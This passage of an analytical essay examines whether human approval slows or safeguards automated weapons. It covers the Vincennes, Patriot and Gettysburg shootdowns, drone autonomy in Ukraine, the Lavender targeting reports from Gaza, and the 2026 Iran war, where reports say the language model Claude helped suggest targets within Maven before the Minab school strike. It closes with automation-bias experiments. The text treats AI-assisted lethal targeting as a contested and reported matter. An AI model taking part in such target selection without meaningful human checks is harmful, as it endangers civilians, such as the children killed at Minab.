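That verdict understates the machine's role. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains where one piece of false information came from. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same airliner. Aegis matched the two ships' tracks, kept the frigate's number for the airliner, and gave the airliner's old number, 4474, to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The software had followed its rules, but they allowed it to reassign a track number while a captain was using that number to decide whether to fire.

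David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, because his ship had picked up none of the electronic emissions of an F-14 and his radar showed the aircraft climbing steadily. He assumed that the crew of the Vincennes had better information and kept his assessment to himself.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The aircraft did not reply to the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The crew fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men aboard.

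The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery. Programmers had written the missile criteria to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made the criteria broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.

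The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. It judged that if they had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time at less than ten seconds, and argues that this made the difference between automatic and manual modes meaningless. The board's figure is more reliable because it had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder. The crew therefore had time to check the system's classification, but they had little information to check it against.

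A Patriot radar later locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported. Nobody was hurt.

The second fatal case, on 2 April, is the clearest accident caused by automatic fire. After the Tornado shootdown, according to Hawley, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. Units left their systems in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 where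 the missile should have been, and the pilot died.

In Hawley's account, the officer did not know, or had forgotten, that the order would open fire. That does not fit Americans for Responsible Innovation's reading of the incident as a person approving a machine's decision. The improvised approval step was part of the cause because it turned a routine instruction into a command to shoot, and nothing in the system indicated the difference.

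A panel of Pentagon advisers, the Defense Science Board (2005), weighed these losses against what Patriot had achieved. Nine ballistic missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending. Crews engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every hostile missile. The board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that air-defense systems shared so little data that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which Iraq did not mount, and the board recommended more operator control.

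The board's figures allow a rough test of the break-even rule. Under the earlier illustrative values, a reviewer catches half of the wrongful shots but causes an extra 5% of hostile missiles to get through. Over the whole campaign, such a reviewer would have saved one of the two aircraft and let through 0.45 of a missile on average. Review then prevents more harm than it causes if a missile that gets through does less than about 2.2 times the harm of a lost aircraft. The balance is closer than the ratio of 4,000 to one suggests. A warhead that hit a crowded barracks could kill far more people than a jet carries, and the coalition also feared chemical warheads. On the other hand, people were involved in both shootdowns, so the software alone might have made more than two errors. Two accidents are also too few to establish an error rate.

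According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had trained Patriot officers mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied". The officers had probably become less likely to catch an error during the years when the automatic mode seemed to make that ability unimportant.

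### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024 (early on 22 December local time), the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the timeline from the Navy's investigation. Both launches came between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The first missile hit a jet whose crew had just ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire.

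The crew was under pressure because the carrier group had struck Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Navy expected. But TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also describes failing equipment. The ship's IFF had been breaking down intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had faults too. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

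The cruiser had also operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not press their doubts hard enough. Investigators also blamed the captain for the decision to shoot, which they called neither responsible nor prudent.

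Like Rogers in 1988, the captain of the Gettysburg was the person who had to approve firing, and he did. Neither man could correct the faulty information in front of him because he had nothing else to go on. Human approval catches errors when the approver has another source of information, such as Carlson's readings on the Sides, and receives it in time. If the approver has only the same faulty data, the approval step adds seconds of delay and does little to prevent errors.

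### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Some accounts add to this list the loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, in which all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) put the loss at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a ground battery, perhaps in automatic mode.

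Later reports suggest that a pilot shot down the three US F-15Es. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal account in which three people familiar with the initial reports said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that a single fighter may have launched three air-to-air missiles while responding to drones, though US officials had not publicly confirmed this. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* noted that air-to-air missiles would help explain why the crews survived.

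Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reported that Iranian pilots said on state television that their raid on a US camp had caused the confusion, an account that flatters them. In September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the Congressional Research Service had listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses. The listing settles that the jets were lost to friendly fire, but not why it happened.

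New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* used the case to warn about AI, while acknowledging that the cause might not be known soon. No public evidence shows that automation played a part. If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a person in the cockpit fired, and the case was a human misidentification under attack, like those involving the Vincennes and the Gettysburg. The same caution applies to a US F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", which does not mention automation.

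### What militaries changed afterward

After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the Navy left captains' authority to fire unchanged and tried to improve the information they receive. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays that show approaching targets and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody was disciplined, and the endorsements to *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) include an instruction to withdraw an administrative censure.

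The response to the Patriot losses was much harsher. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defense, unless its own controllers approved the specific engagement. Hawley writes that this was often impractical against ballistic missiles, because they arrive too quickly, and that it effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more missiles, so the restriction did no harm. If Iraq had fired a tenth missile, the troops below might have been harmed because no one could complete the approval step in time. This is the best example in the record of a constraint that fits the speed argument.

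The U.S. Army (2004) later announced more durable changes, including new hardware, software and procedures. It added oversight to engagement decisions and began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications, using incidents like those of 2003. The British inquiry's reviewer called for an IFF check with a controller after every takeoff and a cockpit warning whenever the IFF equipment failed. In 2017 Hawley reported that the Air Force still held engagement authority, that training was little longer than before, and that crews testing new software still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

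After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy relieved the ship's captain and began 15 training initiatives. It also spent more than $55 million on Aegis software, partly to address a flaw in how Aegis handled identification friend or foe (IFF). The Navy found that the flaw also affected ships other than cruisers.

None of these accidents led the force responsible to remove human checks. The Patriot losses led to new checks, and after the two naval accidents the Navy mainly fixed displays, software and training. The large step away from human checks came after the Army's success in the 1991 war, which left it convinced that it could rely on automatic mode.

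### Did automation wear down the operator's role?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defense systems and looked closely at four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Their cases include Flight 655, the Patriot losses and two later airliners, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. They argue that as militaries handed tasks to machines one at a time, the operator moved from active control to passive supervision. They call the remaining role "minimal but impossibly complex". The operator does nothing for long stretches, then has seconds to understand a situation that the computer has been handling alone.

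Hawley describes the same thing from inside the Army. His investigation of the 2003 losses began with an email in which a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". US policy had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

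Bode and Watts also claim that at least 89 militaries use air-defense systems and that years of use have set an unspoken norm. They argue that states have come to accept a reduced human role as appropriate, which undercuts United Nations negotiations over what human control should mean. This claim is harder to establish than the change in the operator's job. The cases they detail are all failures, so we can't tell from them how often supervision works, and the captain of the Vincennes made an active decision based on bad information.

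Supporters reply that these systems have saved many lives. They can point to Patriot's nine engagements in 2003 and to the more than 200 times Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft by December 2024. Israel credits Iron Dome with intercepting thousands of rockets. Hawley himself supports near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, where operators who trust the machine too little can be as dangerous as those who trust it too much. But interception counts do not measure lives saved, and even the Patriot success that persuaded the Army in 1991 is disputed. Hawley declines to judge it and refers readers to critics who argued that Patriot had mostly missed.

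The lives saved by automatic fire also do not show how many would be lost by requiring human approval, because some of those people would have been safe with the approval step in place. Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missiles over 30 days. The missiles came too fast for a remote headquarters to approve each shot, but they were few enough that a well-informed crew did not have to let the computer choose every target. The lives saved therefore support using automatic fire during salvos, but they give much less support for leaving it on between them.

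Bode and Watts propose three conditions for real control. The operator must understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's output. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defenses. The minimum is based partly on research into how quickly drivers of automated cars take in a scene. The exemption would probably cover the systems that provide most of the group's historical evidence. The battery that shot down the Tornado and killed its crew had one minute, twelve times the proposed minimum. A five-second rule may exclude the worst designs, but Bode and Watts's conditions address what went wrong more directly.

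### Learned software, attack and crowded ground

Patriot and Aegis are largely rule-based. Engineers specified conditions, such as a certain speed and path and no IFF reply, and the same input produces the same classification. When the Tornado met the criteria for a missile, investigators could identify which criteria were too broad and recommend narrower ones. A learned system gets its criteria from examples. Training adjusts many numerical values in a neural network until its outputs fit the data, so no one can find a line of code that caused an aircraft to be classified as a missile.

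Such software can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in imagery. Maven's training data came largely from Afghanistan, and it was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until it added satellite images from Ukraine. Opponents can also cause errors deliberately. Researchers have made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit by putting tape on the sign.

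The policy paper overstates the contrast with older software, though the contrast is real. Patriot's rules were readable, yet the system still surprised its crews by reporting a missile that did not exist. Being able to explain an error afterward helps prevent the next one but does little for the officer at the console. A learned classifier might do better on some of these cases if it could use images or subtler radar features to tell a Tornado from a missile. But it would give less assurance, because a military can inspect a list of criteria before a war, whereas it can only sample a network's behavior through tests.

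Patriot's history also shows that automatic fire becomes more dangerous in a more crowded setting. It suited Safeguard at the edge of space but became dangerous when Patriot used it among 41,000 friendly sorties. Ground combat is more crowded still. Military aircraft carry transponders and file flight plans, and rarely are more than a few dozen near one battery, whereas a street can hold hundreds of people and vehicles without transponders.

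Automatic attack also lacks a safeguard that automatic defense has. A defensive system waits in a known place, so an object flying at it very fast gives some evidence of hostile intent. A parked truck gives no such evidence to a weapon searching for targets. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that some loitering munitions already use computer vision to help recognize targets. People usually approve their strikes, though the munitions appear able to attack without approval. The attacker also tends to have more time, since a crew that holds fire on a truck loses an opportunity, while a ship that holds fire on a missile may be lost. Even the most favorable view of the air-defense record therefore gives little support to automatic attack.

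The Bullfrog, a counter-drone gun that the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, falls between these cases. It detects and tracks drones and automatically aims at them. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a JURIST commentary by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, presents it as an example of weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Automatic aiming alone does not make it one, because a person can still choose the target and decide to fire. It is harder to say whether the precedent of Phalanx would justify letting the Bullfrog fire without a human decision.

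A gun on a fixed mount at the edge of a remote airfield would defend one place against small machines, with only seconds to respond. A drone that appears 800 meters away and flies at 40 meters per second arrives in 20 seconds, which is long enough for an operator to approve one shot but not ten. Winter quotes limits from the April 2026 summary by the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, including a responsible chain of command, effects that people can anticipate, mission parameters that the system cannot significantly change, timely deactivation and a defined perimeter. A gun with a preset arc of fire and a working off switch could meet all of these.

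The comparison weakens when the same gun is mounted on a truck in a town. The perimeter moves with the truck, and friendly troops and civilians may be flying drones that look like the enemy's and carry no transponder. Bullets that miss a drone come down among houses, whereas a ship's stray rounds usually fall into the sea. If the software has learned to recognize drones from images, the crew also cannot read its criteria in advance. An approval step, or at least a rule that the gun fires alone only during an actual swarm, would therefore prevent more harm in a town than on a ship for the same few seconds of delay.

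The problem is most acute at domestic bases, because nearly everything in the air around them is harmless. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memorandum of 28 September 2026 that speeds up counter-drone deployments at these bases. The memorandum targets slow safety reviews, among other obstacles, and instructs officials to treat delay as an operational risk. It also puts a task force in charge of a shared collection of hazard assessments, which could save time without reducing safety if units can reuse each other's findings. However, reviewers might save time by cutting trials, which can reveal faults and errors. Exercises had exposed the weakness of Patriot's encrypted IFF before 2003, and tests that departed from the script continued to expose its crews' errors afterward.

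## Reports from Ukraine, Gaza and the 2026 Iran war

In recent wars, armed forces have used AI largely to attack, where the argument that people react too slowly is harder to apply than in air defense. Militaries still loosened constraints in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, but seldom for that reason. In Ukraine, the main pressures were jamming and a shortage of soldiers. In Gaza and Iran, people still approved strikes, but commanders wanted so many targets so quickly that, by several accounts, the checks behind those approvals became cursory.

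Few of these accounts come from published investigations. Many come from unnamed officers and officials, and some from people who build or command the systems and have an interest in praising them.

### Ukraine: jammed links and missing pilots

The radio link to a first-person-view drone tends to fail near the end of the flight, when hills and buildings block the signal to the low-flying drone and the jammers protecting the target are close. Terminal guidance lets the drone fly this last stretch on its own. After the pilot marks a target on the screen, software on the drone follows the marked shape from one video frame to the next and steers to keep it in the center of the picture, even if the signal disappears.

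With terminal guidance, a person still picks the target, so Directive 3000.09 would class the drone as semi-autonomous. The pilot gives up only the chance to call off the attack after the link fails. A drone flying at 20 meters per second covers the last 500 meters in 25 seconds, which is long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target. But the pilot of a jammed drone without terminal guidance couldn't call off the attack either, and the drone might crash anywhere.

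The best-known figures on hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar's 2025 report for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Bondar put the success rate at 10% to 20% for manually flown drones and 70% to 80% for drones with autonomous guidance. At those rates, a unit would need five to ten drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. These are estimates, not controlled trial results, and her baseline for manually flown drones may be too low. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, which means 20% to 40% reached them. From that baseline, guidance would multiply the success rate by two to four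 instead of about five.

The gain is large on either estimate, and it comes from overcoming jamming rather than from firing sooner. Both armies also counter jamming with drones that unspool a fiber-optic cable behind them. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact, though the spool adds weight and the cable can snag or break. The cable does not speed up the pilot's reactions, so it would not help if slow reactions were the problem.

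The second pressure is a shortage of people. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an article on Ukraine's experience, reports that a Russian drone unit called Rubicon has attacked Ukrainian forces well behind the front since 2024, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Ukrainian frontline units have only 50% to 60% of their authorized strength. Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants to take drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous.

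The first of those steps requires a good connection but doesn't require a machine that picks targets. In late 2025, Ukraine's armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while soldiers controlled them from safe locations and reloaded them every 48 hours. Remote control can protect an operator about as well as full autonomy would, but it frees fewer soldiers because someone must still control the machines, and it fails when the enemy cuts the link. A country that is running out of soldiers therefore has a real reason to go beyond remote control, and a quicker approval step would not remove that reason.

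Ukraine's clearest case for the speed argument is a defensive weapon, the Octopus interceptor drone, which can detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each intercept. The Cipher Brief argues that during a mass attack, requiring approval for every intercept can lead to more civilian and military deaths than supervised automatic fire under preset rules. The article gives no casualty figures for either method, but its reasoning fits the break-even rule, because most unidentified drones heading for a city during a raid are hostile.

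Avengers, a program that searches drone and camera video for Russian forces, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Ukrainian officials say it filters information for people rather than replacing their judgment, but The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may approve what they cannot properly recheck. If each review took five minutes, 25 analysts working 40 hours a week could check all 12,000. Sudden surges would be harder to staff, and Ukraine is so short of soldiers that it may struggle to spare even 25 trained people.

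According to Ukrainian officials, drones accounted for more than 80% of the enemy targets that Ukraine's forces destroyed by the end of 2025. People still chose most of the targets. The Cipher Brief reported during the 2026 Iran war that full autonomy remained rare and that most systems used autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or fly the last stretch. Bondar and Mande gave a similar account in mid-2026.

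### Gaza: twenty seconds per target

Most of what the public knows about review times in Gaza comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender as a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army had approved wide use of the list after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 10% of them wrong.

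If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch almost none of those errors, so the reviewer's catch rate in the break-even rule would be close to zero.

The Israeli military disputed this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal and military criteria. Records of how long analysts took and how often they rejected a name could settle the disagreement, but the military has not published them.

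The second loosened constraint was a limit on harm to civilians. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reported that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier conflicts, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be harmed. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules after the attack but said its forces had followed the law.

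The need to react quickly explains little of this. Deciding when to strike was urgent because a man on the list could leave a building within minutes, but there was time to check whether he belonged on the list. Twenty minutes of review for each of the 37,000 names would have taken 100 analysts about three weeks. Abraham's sources described pressure from superiors for more targets, and software made it easy to supply them. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that an Israeli system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 Gaza war, whereas officers had once found 50 a year. His figures don't show how many of the system's targets were correct.

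### Iran: the Maven system and the tempo of strikes

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched an air campaign. The Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for them, according to US officials cited by Klare in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven is a decision-support system made by the US company Palantir that combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary critical of the Pentagon, Hudson writes that the US carried out 13,500 strikes and that Maven supported almost all of them.

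According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven lets staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites defense analysts who said people working without such tools could not have kept up the pace.

Reports differ on the role of Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic that ran inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US officials told the New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer accepts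 it. A thousand suggestions in a day averages about one every 86 seconds, although staff may have prepared much of the list before the war.

There is a military case for such a pace. Once the first bombs fall, an enemy can hide its missile launchers and disperse its commanders, so a target worth hitting in the first hour may be empty by the second. That is a reason to strike many places at once, but it gives no reason to select and check fixed targets in the same hour, since staff can do that weeks earlier.

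The best-documented loosening of constraints came before the war, and speed was not the main reason for it. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, reported that in 2025 the Pentagon ended a program that called for mapping where civilians were and analyzing the risks to them before an attack. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel described wider changes, including lower authorization levels for lethal force and broader target categories. Hegseth had made "lethality" the priority. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one.

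### The strike on the Minab school

The deadliest reported strike of the war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first morning. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the fullest account. The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had once belonged to the base, but the Iranians had fenced it off and converted it more than a decade earlier. After bombs began falling on Tehran, the staff called parents to collect their children. One father picked up his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

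The evidence that a US missile hit the school is strong. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported that fragments in photographs released by Iran's state broadcaster appear consistent with a US-made Tomahawk cruise missile, though CNN could not confirm that the fragments came from the school. Michigan Public (2026) reported, citing an unnamed US official, that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) noted that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump nevertheless said in June that he did not think it was a US strike.

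A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly, as quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. Applying a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The United States denies carrying out that strike. The finding of recklessness implies that planners chose the school building without making sure what it was, although Anzalone's opening statement that the United States "intentionally targeted" the building could suggest that they knew children were inside.

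The school stayed on the target list even though one analyst had identified it as a school as early as 2019, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press. The official said the information did not reach the people who develop targets. A letter to Hegseth on Senator Kaine's website complains that the military kept revalidating the building as a legitimate target. The Washington Post (2026) and outside experts found signs of the building's new use in satellite images, where separate entrances had appeared by early 2016, and Google Earth showed a play area by 2017.

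The intelligence databases also contained warnings. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites unnamed sources who said senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. The warnings called for someone to verify the old information again, and recent images would have given that person reason to doubt it, although the warnings themselves would not have told commanders that the building was a school.

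If these sources are right, commanders gave up a check to save time, in line with the speed argument, and killed more than 100 children as a result. But they did not need to react quickly. The building had been in the files for years, and the United States and Israel chose when the war began. A Tomahawk takes more than half an hour to fly 500 km, so saving a few minutes on approval would hardly have mattered. If rechecking a target takes an analyst 30 minutes, 50 analysts could recheck 1,000 targets in ten hours.

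### Whether AI contributed

In March, US officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably an ordinary human mistake. Unnamed sources told Semafor much the same. These statements came before the military had finished its inquiry, and some of the people who made them may have wanted to protect a system the military had come to depend on.

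They also address only the narrow question of whether an algorithm proposed the school. Even if none did, software that lets staff assemble targets faster increases the number of old records that someone has to recheck. Keeping the same error rate then requires more checking, and the Pentagon had less. Before the war, Hegseth had reduced the size of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that this stopped the center's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

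Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Minab strike supports the warning whether or not AI contributed, because the people who approved it relied on a record that was years out of date. The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg also relied on wrong information, but they had only minutes to find better information, while the planners of the Minab strike had years.

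Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If the report is accurate, the military is using software to strengthen a constraint. People are slow at comparing new satellite images with old ones, and a program that flagged every building with a new wall or playground could speed up the checks without removing them. The program would help only if commanders acted on its flags, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings from the existing system.

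Much about the strike remains unknown. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and Central Command then held on to it. Cohen reported that a US official told CNN the failures went back years and the military needed to examine them further. In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility within a month. The public accounts from Minab do not establish whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target that day, which commanders saw the warnings, or how long anyone spent reviewing the target. Without a public count of how many of the other 13,500 strikes hit the wrong building, nobody can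 calculate an error rate.

### No force to compare

To measure how much a constraint reduces military effectiveness, researchers would need to compare two similar forces fighting the same enemy, one that kept the constraint and one that dropped it. None of these wars allows that comparison. Ukraine comes closest, because some of its units have terminal guidance and others do not. But commanders may give new equipment to their best crews first, and those crews would hit more targets than others with any drone.

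Israel's military reportedly shortened reviews and raised the limit on civilian deaths within the same few weeks. The United States adopted faster planning software, cut the staff who protect civilians, lowered the authorization level for lethal force and reportedly bypassed its own warnings, all within about a year. Because these changes overlapped, nobody can tell from the outcomes in Gaza and Iran how much harm each one caused, or which of them brought any military benefit. The benefits are especially hard to measure because a count of strikes doesn't show which capabilities the enemy lost.

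Field reports also leave out the events that matter most for judging an approval step. Reporters rarely learn that a reviewer stopped a wrongful strike, or that a launcher drove away while an officer waited for permission. Public accounts therefore undercount both the errors that approval prevents and the opportunities lost while waiting for it, and outsiders cannot tell which number is larger.

The Cipher Brief proposes regular audits of how often people overrule or change what the software recommends, and suggests treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign. If militaries also checked a sample of the approved targets in their own records against later evidence, they could estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, which is the number most needed to apply the break-even rule.

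## Experiments on human supervisors and on language models

Experimenters can measure how often people catch a machine's errors, because they decide in advance which of its answers are wrong. They can also give language models military decisions that nobody would let them make in a real war. Both kinds of test bear on the argument for removing human approval to gain speed. The approval step wastes time if reviewers catch very little, but removing it leads to more mistakes if models decide badly when left alone.

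### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, a teammate described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

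Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, they switched about 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and about 2 points more often if the survey said the algorithm had been extensively tested. Their background in AI mattered more. The predicted switching rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, rose to 25% for those who knew a little, and fell to 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn see the rise as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among people who know just enough to be overconfident.

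The advice was often right, so a switch was not necessarily a mistake. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, switches corrected an error about half the time for those who knew little about AI and nearly 70% of the time for those who knew a lot. But the average participant identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how untrained people treat advice on a task they can't do well than of how radar operators behave.

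### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see that the advice was wrong.

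| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all AI-advised rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of rounds with wrong advice (statistical model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Machine errors caught (rough estimate) | 69% | 34% |
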